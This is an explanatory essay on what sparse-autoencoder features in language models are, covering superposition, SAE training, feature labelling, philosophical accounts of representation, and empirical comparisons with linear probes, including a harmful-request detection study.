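# Sparse-autoencoder features: detectors, parts of a structured code, or products of the method

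## How a sparse autoencoder finds features, and what a representation has to do

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts, called features, that a person can recognise. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic, and obtained features that fire on sarcasm, errors in code, discussions of neuroscience and descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network does by finding the mechanisms inside it.

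People who work with features disagree about what they are. Some think a feature is a detector that activates when a certain condition is present in the text. Others treat features as elements of a code in which the relations among elements also represent something, as distances between points do on a map. Some also suspect that features reflect the SAE more than the network under study. Judging between these views requires knowing how the method works and what it takes for a state inside a physical system to represent something, which is an old question in the philosophy of cognitive science.

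Interpretability researchers use "feature" for several things, including single neurons, directions and the nodes of circuits (*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, 2026). Here a feature is one unit of a trained SAE, together with its firing pattern and the direction it adds to the SAE's output. Calling a unit a feature does not imply that the network uses it.

### Directions and superposition

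A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. Just as two numbers define an arrow on a sheet of paper, the hundreds or thousands of numbers in an activation vector define an arrow in a space with that many dimensions.

Interpreting such a list one number at a time mostly fails. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so knowing that it is active tells us very little about the input. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

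An alternative is to look for meaning in directions that may involve many neurons at once. In the simple version described by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) in *Toy Models of Superposition*, each property the network represents has its own direction $W_i$. If several properties are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the activation vector is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$. The best-known evidence comes from language models' vectors for single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", though some have since criticized this finding.

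When the directions are at right angles to one another, later computation can recover each strength exactly by taking the dot product of the activation vector with the corresponding direction. This means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. But a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably has to track far more than $n$ properties.

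Superposition means storing more directions than a space has dimensions. It can work because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension of the space. But the directions interfere with each other, so when one property is present, the readings for other properties also move off zero. If each property is absent from most inputs, properties are rarely present together and the interference does little harm.

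Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in networks small enough to draw. One network takes a list of five made-up properties and compresses it into two numbers by multiplying it by a matrix $W$. It is trained to restore the five by multiplying by the transpose of $W$, adding a bias and applying a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When the properties are nearly always present, the trained network stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. When each property is absent 80 per cent of the time, it stores four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stores all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a property at strength 1 produces a reading of about 0.31 for each neighbour. A negative bias can push these readings below zero, where the ReLU removes them. Elhage and colleagues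 thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Superposition in large models is still a hypothesis, though many interpretability researchers treat it as a working assumption.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If a model stores its properties in superposition, recovering them means finding both their directions and their strengths. Even when the directions are known, no efficient general method is known for finding the exact sparsest set of strengths behind a given vector. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic algorithms and settled on the SAE as an approximation that takes little compute, partly because it can handle billions of data points. They also worried that a more powerful algorithm might recover features from the activations that the model itself could not read. An SAE is built much like a layer of the model, so its ability to recover features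 should be similar.

The SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a list of feature activations, one number per feature:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the list of encoder weights for feature $i$ and $b_i$ is its bias. A feature stays off unless the dot product is large enough to bring the sum above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from the feature activations:

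$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$. The reconstruction is the sum of a fixed offset $\mathbf{c}$ and the decoder directions of the active features, each scaled by its feature's activation. The features of an SAE make up its dictionary, which typically has many more entries than the activation vector has dimensions.

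Training adjusts the weights so as to make a certain quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over a great many activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation. The number $\lambda$ sets how much error to accept for a sparser code. The penalty is essential because, with more features than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to rebuild a vector perfectly, and most of them are uninteresting. The loss has no term for the text, human concepts, or what the model later does with the vector.

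Versions of the method differ in detail. In the equations above, every decoder direction has length 1, as in the SAEs of Bricken and colleagues. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary and multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction. Without this factor, training could shrink the penalty by pairing tiny activations with very long directions, without making the code any sparser. *Position* (2025) describes a variant called TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest activations. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still define their SAEs by essentially the same encoder and decoder as above.

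Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, each of 512 numbers. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to about a third unexplained. Large dictionaries also waste features. In the largest, about 65 per cent were "dead", meaning that they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

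### Three directions in two dimensions

The arithmetic is easy to follow on a small case. Take a dictionary of three features whose decoder directions have length 1 and stand 120 degrees apart in a plane:

$$\mathbf{d}_1 = (1, 0), \quad \mathbf{d}_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad \mathbf{d}_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

In this example, the encoder's matrix is the transpose of the decoder's, so both use the same directions, and every bias is zero. This is already superposition, because there are three directions in only two dimensions.

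When the input is the vector $(2, 0)$, its dot products with the three directions are $2$, $-1$ and $-1$. The two values of $-1$ are interference, but the ReLU sets them to zero because they are negative. This leaves one active feature with activation 2, so the decoder returns $2\mathbf{d}_1 = (2, 0)$, which matches the input exactly.

The reconstruction is less accurate when two properties occur together. If the first and second are both present at strength 1, the activation vector is $\mathbf{d}_1 + \mathbf{d}_2 = (\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, which has length 1. The reading for feature 1 is now $1 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$, because $\mathbf{d}_2$ points partly away from $\mathbf{d}_1$ and cancels half of its contribution. The reading for feature 2 is also $\tfrac12$, for the same reason. Feature 3 has a reading of $-1$ and stays off. The decoder returns $\tfrac12\mathbf{d}_1 + \tfrac12\mathbf{d}_2$,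 which has the right direction but half the right length.

The dictionary could rebuild the vector perfectly with activations of 1 and 1, but the encoder, which uses a single dot product per feature, fails to find them. Real SAEs reduce this problem by letting a feature's encoder weights differ from its decoder direction. Bricken and colleagues found that where features had similar decoder directions, their encoder weights pointed further apart, which reduced the crosstalk. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated their work, measured a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's encoder weights and its decoder direction, where 1 would mean that they point the same way. In his view, the encoder serves to distinguish the feature from its neighbours, while the decoder approximates the direction that the feature "really" has.

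A better encoder would not remove the whole difficulty, because the sparsity penalty also favors weaker activations. The exact code in the example has no error and a penalty of $2\lambda$. The half-strength code has an error of $\tfrac14$ and a penalty of $\lambda$, so it has the lower loss when $\lambda$ exceeds $\tfrac14$. An SAE's activations therefore depend on the researcher's choice of $\lambda$ as well as on the input vector.

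### How a feature gets its label

Training produces a numbered list of unnamed features. To label a feature, researchers run a large body of text through the model and the SAE, collect the passages on which the feature fires most strongly, and look for what they have in common. A person, or increasingly another language model, then writes a short description. Templeton and colleagues drew their illustrations from the top 20 texts for each feature.

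Top examples can mislead, however, because many polysemantic neurons look specific when they fire most strongly but respond to many different things at weaker activations. Bricken and colleagues therefore sampled from the whole range of activation. One of them scored samples from 162 features and neurons out of 14, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the annotator could not even form a hypothesis. The team also had Claude write an explanation of each feature from 49 examples and then, in a fresh conversation, use the explanation to predict how strongly the feature would fire on 60 others. Claude's predictions were better for features than for neurons. Templeton and colleagues used a simpler check, in which Claude 3 Opus rated how well a feature's description fitted the text on which the feature fired, from 0 for irrelevant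 to 3 for a clean match.

One of the features that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely is labelled "Arabic script". Text in that script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active. The latter share rose from 25 per cent where the feature was barely active to 98 per cent at activations above 5. The feature also did not fire on some Arabic text, including several instances of the prefix "al-", on which a different feature fired. The label is therefore a fair summary of the strong activations but describes the weak ones rather loosely.

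All of this concerns what activates a feature. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) mentions a second way to label one, which is to intervene on the model along the feature's decoder direction and observe what changes. *SAEVerbalizer* also generates its explanations from the decoder direction. An output-side label may differ from an input-side label. When the two agree, that is some evidence about the network, because the SAE's training did not involve the model's later computation.

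### Vehicle and content

The claim that a feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge is stronger than the claim that it fires on text about the bridge. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes the philosophical concept of representation from an operational use of the word, which engineers need and which is harmless. Under the philosophical concept, a representation must have determinate content, and a statistical relation to many possible objects and conditions is not enough to give it that content.

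Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the state that does the representing, such as the lines of ink on a map. The content is what the vehicle represents, such as the stretch of country the map shows. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) says that vehicles act on other vehicles and eventually produce the system's behaviour, whereas the content is the condition outside the system that makes this causal chain understandable.

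Interpretability research often conflates a representation's content (what is represented) with its vehicle (what in the network represents it). *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, collects examples from well-known papers in which "feature" means a floppy-ear detector inside a vision model in one sentence and something in the picture, like a dog's head, in another. Separating content from vehicle lets researchers ask both *what* a network represents and *how* it does so. For an SAE feature, the candidate content is whatever the label names. The vehicle is less obvious, but it could be the pattern in the activation vector that the decoder direction picks out, which need not coincide with any neuron. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) stresses that vehicles in neural networks can be quite abstract, and are not in general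 individual neurons or even sets of neurons.

### The job description challenge

Distinguishing vehicle from content does not settle whether a given state is a vehicle at all. In *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of his book *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) imagines a biologist who claims that some organ contains a pump, but explains its pumping by saying that it absorbs a certain chemical. The structure may exist and be important, but it sounds more like a sponge than a pump. Ramsey argues that anyone who posits an inner representation must likewise explain how the state serves as a representation in the system, which he calls the job description challenge. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, makes the same point about kidneys. Tubules and hormones explain how a kidney filters blood, so someone who insisted that the kidney does it with representations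 would have to say what the word adds.

Morgan finds three demands at the centre of Ramsey's challenge. A representation has to be about something. It has to be capable of misrepresenting, or being about something that is not the case. And its content has to be relevant to what it does, as when I greet someone warmly because I take them for a friend, but would act differently if I took them for an enemy. Ramsey does not offer these as a strict definition, since he thinks our ordinary notion of representation is a loose cluster of features that no definition will capture. But he insists that a theory explain in mechanistic terms how a state meets them. The theory cannot appeal to a reader, as we can with a road sign and its drivers, because there is no reader inside a brain or a network, and positing one would only raise the same question about the reader's own representations.

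An account of representation can also be too permissive. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed that an entity $X$ designates an entity $Y$, relative to some process, if the process takes $X$ as input and its behaviour then depends on $Y$. Ramsey objects that his digestion sometimes takes a cold beer as input, and what it does next depends on what he has already eaten, yet the beer does not designate his dinner. It is also not enough that a system can be described in representational terms, because one can describe a rock as believing that it should stay still.

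It is important not to confuse the challenge with the question of where content comes from. The position of a compass needle depends on magnetic north, and that dependence explains why the needle carries information about north. It does not explain what makes the compass a representational device, which is that somebody uses the needle to find their way. With SAE features, the record of firing is like the first of these facts. It supplies a candidate content and leaves open whether anything in the network uses it. (Ramsey's own view, which is much disputed, is that a state which merely responds to a condition and passes the effect along does not meet the challenge.)

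The requirement that a representation be able to misrepresent is also hard to apply. When the Arabic-script feature fires weakly on text in another script, it may be misrepresenting the text, or its content may be broader than its label. Researchers can't tell which from the firing pattern alone, because they derived the label from that same pattern, so something else has to determine what the feature is supposed to represent. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts a closely related test for neural networks from the philosopher Harding, with the criteria of Information, Use and Misrepresentation. Counting the texts on which a feature fires provides evidence mainly about Information.

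### Lanterns, bees and maps

States that do represent can do so in different ways. In *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, Shea develops a distinction between these ways that he owes partly to Peter Godfrey-Smith. The simplest case is a set of separate signals, each with its own meaning, which Shea calls a nominal system. In Paul Revere's lantern code, from the American Revolution, one lantern meant the British were coming by land and two meant they were coming by sea. The number of lanterns served only to tell the signals apart, so the two could have been swapped as long as everyone knew. The alarm calls of vervet monkeys work the same way, with one call each for eagles, snakes and leopards.

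A honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the more waggles in the dance, the farther away the nectar. Similar dances stand for similar distances because a single rule covers all the dances. A set of unconnected signals would not count as organised, even if similar signals happened to have similar meanings. Shea calls the bees' system "mere organization". It is "mere" because the relation *between* two dances carries no content. Bees react to the number of waggles in the dance they follow, and never to the difference between two dances.

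A map is also a structural representation, which Shea defines as one where a relation between the vehicles represents a relation between the things those vehicles represent. For example, the distance between two dots on a map represents the distance between two towns. Shea's example from the brain is the hippocampus, which contains "place cells", neurons whose activity tracks where an animal is. The same cells also fire when the animal is not moving through those places, in chains that correspond to possible routes, and picking the shortest chain is a way of picking the shortest route. When one place cell sets off another, this represents the two places as close together, and the route-finding depends on that relation. Shea regards this as a plausible case rather than an established one.

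A network can compute with an organised family of states that isn't a map, so finding such a family in use doesn't show that the network contains a map. For example, some neurons fire faster the more objects an animal sees. If a third neuron combines the rates of two such neurons, its own rate can stand for the sum of the two numbers. The addition works because the rates are related to the numbers in an orderly way, but no relation between the first two neurons stands for anything.

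The relevant relations in an SAE's dictionary include the angles between decoder directions. If features are separate signals, the angle between two of them has no meaning and reflects only how the network stored them. If features form an organised family, neighbouring directions stand for similar things in a systematic way. For features to form a structural representation, an angle or some other relation between them must stand for a relation in the world, and later layers must be sensitive to the relation between the features.

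The geometry alone is not enough to tell these cases apart. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses three directions 120 degrees apart, as in the worked example, to illustrate how a network might store "rock", "paper" and "scissors", whose relations matter to the game. It contrasts this structural interference with incidental interference, where the overlap means nothing. For example, marine biology and abstract algebra rarely appear in the same text, so a network can save space by storing them in the same dimensions. Both structural and incidental interference could produce three directions in a plane.

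### Role and ownership

Apart from what role a feature plays, there is the question of whether it belongs to the network itself or only to the SAE trained on it. This report calls a quantity a network variable if the network's later computation reads it and depends on it. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, and they didn't take a side. A reader commenting on the LessWrong essay similarly distinguished features found by their local statistics from those found by their effect on the whole computation.

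The two questions can have different answers, as the triangle shows. Suppose the layers after the one under study use only the first of the two numbers in the activation vector. Directions $\mathbf{d}_2$ and $\mathbf{d}_3$ both have $-\tfrac12$ in first place, so those layers cannot distinguish them. The SAE still has three features, and each may fire on its own kind of text and have a clear label, but the difference between features 2 and 3 has no effect on what the network does. The only network variable here is the first number. A feature can also fail in the opposite way, by matching a variable that later layers do read but that only passes an effect along. The feature is then the network's own, but Ramsey's challenge remains unanswered.

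## The view that features are detectors

The simplest account of an SAE feature is that it is a detector, or what Ramsey calls a receptor. On this account, the Golden Gate Bridge feature detects text about the bridge roughly as a smoke alarm detects smoke. What the feature represents does not depend on its relations to other features, just as what a smoke alarm indicates does not depend on other alarms.

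### When the bridge feature fires

The strongest evidence for this account comes from the bridge feature, which Templeton and colleagues found in their largest dictionary. Claude 3 Opus rated how well the label fitted about 1,000 of the tokens on which the feature fired. Where the feature fired strongly, the passages all fitted closely, and essentially all referred to the bridge. The feature also fired more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. The team picked this feature because it was easy to interpret, so its scores are weak evidence about the average feature. However, a random sample of features was also more specific than a random sample of neurons.

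The feature does not depend on English. Templeton and colleagues ran the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge through the model in several languages, including Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. In each language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also fires on photographs of the bridge, even though the team trained the SAE only on text.

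Some features respond to conditions that no list of keywords could capture. One fires on a misspelt variable name in Python, on similar bugs in two other programming languages, and on division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Another fires on a function's name if the function adds numbers, but not if a function with the same name multiplies them.

The weak activations are harder to reconcile with this view. Templeton and colleagues thought that the strength of an activation might reflect confidence, or that the feature might respond more weakly to related ideas than to central examples. They also considered interference between directions, flaws in the SAE and a slightly wrong label as explanations. Rounding weak activations down to zero can make features more specific with little increase in reconstruction error. But while a smoke alarm's maker sets its threshold by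 the danger of fire, a researcher who discards weak activations may just be choosing the threshold that makes the label fit.

### What labelling takes for granted

Labelling a feature by the inputs that activate it most strongly already treats it as a detector, because it assumes that the feature means whatever activates it. This method could not show that a feature's meaning came from its place among other features or from what later layers do with it. The detector-like labels it produces are therefore not independent evidence for the detector view. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data whose true features are known, makes the same assumption explicit by scoring each SAE unit as a yes-or-no classifier for the true feature it matches best.

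Even as a test of detection, looking at the firing record covers only half of the matter. Two probabilities are relevant:

$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{condition present} \mid \text{feature fires})$$

$$\text{sensitivity} = P(\text{feature fires} \mid \text{condition present})$$

Statisticians usually call specificity in this sense precision. A feature that fired on ten out of a hundred passages about the bridge, and on nothing else, would have a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.1. Its top examples would all be about the bridge, so they would not reveal the low sensitivity. The ratings by Claude 3 Opus measure specificity. Templeton and colleagues said sensitivity was harder to measure, and offered the Wikipedia sentences only as a basic check.

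### Ramsey's argument against receptors

Ramsey denies that scoring well on both would make a feature a representation. In a later chapter of his book, *The receptor notion and its problems* (2007), he argues that the states neuroscientists call detectors fail the job description challenge, because nothing these states do requires them to function as representations.

He criticizes the idea that a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Neuroscientists seem to assume this when they say that cells in the visual cortex represent edges, or that cells in a frog's brain represent flies. But water and oxygen reliably cause iron to rust, and nobody thinks the rust represents them.

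The firing pin of a gun is a more difficult example because it has a function. The gunmaker put it there so that pulling the trigger moves it and its movement sets off the round. An engineer can explain all this by saying that the pin passes on the force. Adding that the pin represents the state of the trigger explains nothing further. In *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, Sprevak (2011) sums up the objection by saying that the dependence of one state on another provides the whole explanation, with no contribution from content. Ramsey draws the same conclusion about edge-detecting cells, which he prefers to call causal relays.

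Much the same argument applies to the bridge feature. Text about the bridge makes the feature fire, and if the network uses that direction, the firing makes words such as "San Francisco" more likely to follow. By Ramsey's standard, describing these steps explains what happens, and "represents the Golden Gate Bridge" is only a convenient name for the relay.

### Recruitment, use and selection

In 1988, the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed a stricter condition, that a state represents something if it depends on that thing and became part of the system's processing because of that dependence. This excludes rust, which depends on water but isn't part of any system's processing for that reason. The condition also allows for error. If a frog evolved to use certain cells because they indicate flies, those cells misrepresent a small pellet as a fly when it sets them off.

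Ramsey knew this proposal and chose the firing pin partly to answer it, since the gunmaker installed the pin because its movement depends on the trigger. Akagi reports two further objections in *Representation Re-construed*. First, a part can malfunction without misrepresenting anything, as a failing heart does, so having a function does not explain how a state can be wrong *about* something. Second, a part that a system acquired because it carries information need not have the function of carrying information.

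Sprevak grants that a state can satisfy Dretske's conditions without being a representation, but he disputes what Ramsey infers about the brain. Ramsey accepts that the parts of an internal model are representations, because an animal can use them as stand-ins for things in the world when it works out what to do. Sprevak sees no reason why a receptor could not be such a stand-in. Neuroscientists treat edge detectors as contributing to a wider model of the scene, which they use to explain why the animal succeeds. What a receptor responds to could then determine what it represents, while its use in the wider system makes it a representation. I find this the most convincing reply, but it doesn't much help someone who has only a record of when a feature fires.

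Akagi argues that Ramsey misreads scientists. If they followed the receptor rule, they would say that firing pins represent triggers, and they don't. He suggests that they apply the rule only to parts of systems that they see as organisms, in a loose sense that requires goals, behaviour and mechanisms that produce the behaviour. Frogs easily qualify, guns don't, and Herbert, a robot that collected soda cans in a laboratory at MIT, is a borderline case. A language model would presumably be another, and researchers would be more willing to say that its features represent things the more they saw it as pursuing goals. Akagi's account defends scientists against the charge of absurdity, but it doesn't show that they are right, because it describes when people ascribe representations and leaves open which states really are representations.

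Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply the tradition that includes Dretske to language models. They ask whether a model trained on text can have internal states that are about the world, independently of how people interpret them. They argue that such a state must carry information about something, and that training must have selected it because carrying that information helped the model do its task.

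The information can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because other people's testimony connects them to it. Text connects a model to the world in a similar way.

Selection is harder to establish, because a model's first stage of training only requires it to predict the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the clearest case is later training that rewards factually accurate answers. Accuracy depends on the world, so this training favours internal states that track the world. They argue more tentatively that prediction alone can sometimes be enough. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network trained on records of Othello games. Certain directions in its activations encode whether each square is empty, the current player's or the opponent's. When researchers edited the activations to flip a square, the network's predicted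 moves changed to suit the altered board.

This condition is stronger than reliable firing, but it will not satisfy Ramsey, who rejects the step from "selected because it carries information" to "has the job of representing". It also means that no firing record could establish that a feature represents something in Coelho Mollo and Millière's sense. They imagine an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match a trained model's exactly, and they hold that its states would represent nothing, because nothing selected them. Yet an SAE applied to the two models would produce identical firing records.

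The argument from selection has another gap. It relies on the network's training history, but SAE features are learned in a separate training process that rewards only accurate and sparse reconstruction of activation vectors. The argument therefore applies to a feature only if the feature matches some state that the network's training favoured.

### The word, a mention or the bridge

Even if the bridge feature is a detector, it is not obvious what it detects. It could be the words "Golden Gate Bridge", a mention of the bridge in any form, or the steel structure itself.

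The Wikipedia test shows that the Golden Gate Bridge feature does not depend on the English words. It fires on the Russian article, which translates the name, and on the Greek one, which spells it out in Greek letters. Other features follow the wording more closely. On the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active features include one for the word "bridge" in many languages and another for phrases that contain "Golden Gate".

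Not every feature passes a test of this sort. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms". They measured it by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect). The feature scored 0.99 at picking out English sentences that contained the phrase "living room", but only 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages, and the feature fired most on the English and not at all on the French. This means the feature is much closer to a detector of an English phrase than of mentions of living rooms.

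Deciding whether the feature detects mentions of the bridge or the bridge itself is harder, because the model's only information about the bridge comes from text and pictures. The two candidates differ in what would count as a mistake. Suppose a traveller describes a bridge in Lisbon and wrongly calls it the Golden Gate Bridge. Firing would be correct if the feature detects mentions, but a mistake if it is supposed to indicate that the passage describes the actual Golden Gate Bridge.

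Philosophers call a version of this the disjunction problem. A frog's cells respond to both flies and pellets. If a state represents whatever reliably causes it, the cells represent "fly or pellet", and responding to a pellet is never an error. By the same reasoning, the bridge feature, which fires weakly on other landmarks, would be a perfectly accurate detector of "the bridge or somewhere like it".

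A history of selection can resolve the problem by favouring one of these contents over the others. Information about a passage's topic helps predict the next word whether or not the passage is true, which suggests that the state represents a mention of the bridge. Training for factual accuracy favours tracking the bridge itself. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, the state's content could therefore change during this later training even if it kept firing on exactly the same texts.

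Some features also fire when the text doesn't mention the thing they represent. Templeton and colleagues gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were active, although the sentence names neither. One can still call the California feature a detector of California's relevance, but it then responds to something the model has inferred, rather than something present in the input, as an edge or a fly would be.

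### How reliably features fire

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured sensitivity without relying on a label. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages on which it fired. They gave these to the language model GPT-4.1-mini, without a description of the feature, and had it write ten new passages of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires.

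The main test used an SAE with about a million features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 language models. Most features scored well. But of 1,347 features that looked highly interpretable on the standard automated test, 82 (about 6 per cent) fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 (about 2 per cent) fired on at most a fifth.

Tian and colleagues checked whether the failures were due to poor imitations by GPT-4.1-mini. They had people compare 62 of the passages that had failed to activate a feature with passages that had succeeded, unlabelled and mixed in with controls. The annotators rated 79 per cent of the failures "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83 per cent of genuine examples, so the imitations were nearly as good.

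Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries. It was between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. The same decline appeared across seven SAE designs. These averages probably overstate the features' sensitivity, because Tian and colleagues left out features that fired too rarely to supply 15 passages and features that often stopped firing when the passages were shortened. This removed 51 per cent of the features in the smaller Gemma Scope dictionaries and 79 per cent in the largest. The remaining features were mostly common ones that do not need much context.

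### Features against linear probes

Researchers can also judge features by comparing them with detectors that people build on purpose, such as linear probes. To make a linear probe, they collect activation vectors from texts labelled as having or lacking some property, and fit a direction whose dot product with the vectors is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. An SAE feature has almost the same form, since it also takes a dot product and applies a threshold, but the SAE finds its directions without labelled examples.

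Kantamneni and colleagues made this comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline made the front page. For each task, they selected a small set of features, usually 16 or 128, whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a classifier on those. They then tested whether adding SAE features to the options would improve results for a researcher who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. With plenty of data, this researcher would choose the SAE in 14 tasks, and average performance would fall slightly. The results were similar when data was scarce or unbalanced. When the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, as with the French living rooms, an ordinary probe often generalised better than one trained on SAE features.

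A post on the same work, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, describes how SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the team found a stronger method to compare them with. For example, when Kantamneni and colleagues used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, SAEs beat ordinary probes on 19.6 per cent of datasets, but only on 8.7 per cent once the ordinary probes could also draw on the whole text.

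One feature, which fires on ungrammatical sentences, scored an AUC of only 0.76 against the labels of a standard grammar dataset, but many of its apparent errors were errors in the dataset. A vote among three language models on 1,000 of the sentences contradicted a quarter of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, this single feature did better than either an ordinary probe or a classifier using 128 features. Both had been trained on the faulty labels, which were not used to train the SAE.

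Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a more demanding test in 2025, trying to detect harmful intent in chatbot requests. Some requests were disguised by "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The team trained classifiers on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. A linear probe was almost perfect on the new jailbreaks, with an AUC above 0.99. Single SAE features could not fit the training data. Classifiers using about 20 features fitted it well but did noticeably worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks, though the team had expected them to do better. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

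Smith and colleagues could not tell why. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would not capture it with a few features. Or the concepts may be there and the SAE may have missed or blurred them. The SAE certainly lost some information, since probes trained on its reconstructions did slightly worse on the new jailbreaks than probes trained on the original activation vectors. The results contributed to the team's decision to lower the priority of SAE research.

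Losing to a probe is weaker evidence against the detector view than it may seem. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports a similar gap in a physics model, where a probe predicted one kind of error with an AUC of 0.925 and no single feature passed the test for it. The paper points out that a probe has the labels and can combine every dimension of the activation vector, so it would be expected to do better. A poor score shows that the dictionary has no good detector for the concept the researcher chose, but its features may still be good detectors of other things. Templeton and colleagues had found similar gaps in their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of them.

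A good score is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs whose core components kept their random starting values throughout training. When researchers picked the best single feature for each concept, these partly random SAEs did about as well as fully trained ones. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

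### Bad labels and bad detectors

Some of the failures above come from the label alone. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified references to Italy with an AUC of 0.989, while its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". They picked it from 128 candidates, so the warning about chance applies here too. The living-room feature detects an English phrase very well, and only its label is too broad. Tian and colleagues noticed that adding automatic descriptions to their prompts made the new passages *less* likely to activate the feature, apparently because the descriptions were too general.

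But a defender of the detector view cannot explain every mismatch between a feature and its label by saying that the label is wrong. A feature's activation is a fixed function of the activation vector, so every feature perfectly detects the condition that $\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i$ is greater than zero. If any condition counts, the view cannot be false and is uninformative. The condition must be one that can be stated without mentioning the feature.

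Some features may have no such condition. *DECODE* (2026) describes pairs of features that divide a subject such as mathematics between them on no discernible principle, with each firing on an arbitrary share of the terms. Each feature looks clean when examined alone. A better label would not help, because the only accurate one would be a list of the terms the feature fires on. Feature absorption, in which a more specific feature fires in place of a general one on some inputs, can leave similar gaps in what the general feature fires on.

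Such a boundary may follow a distinction that the network uses but people do not recognise. In a later post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the idea that the contents of a model's states may not match human concepts at all. Firing records cannot show whether the boundary follows such a distinction or is arbitrary. That would require testing whether the network's later layers process the terms on either side of the boundary differently. If they do not, the network has no detector there for the feature to match.

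## The view that features are parts of a structured code

On the structured-code view, a feature's content comes from how the network's later layers use it and how it relates to other features, somewhat as a chess piece is a bishop because of how it moves, whatever its shape.

This view covers several claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another. One claim is that a feature's content depends on its use in later computation. Another is that relations between features match relations in the world. A third is that the network's architecture computes with relations between vectors. A fourth is that an item gets its meaning from its nearness to other items, whether or not any computation depends on that nearness.

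### Use in the network

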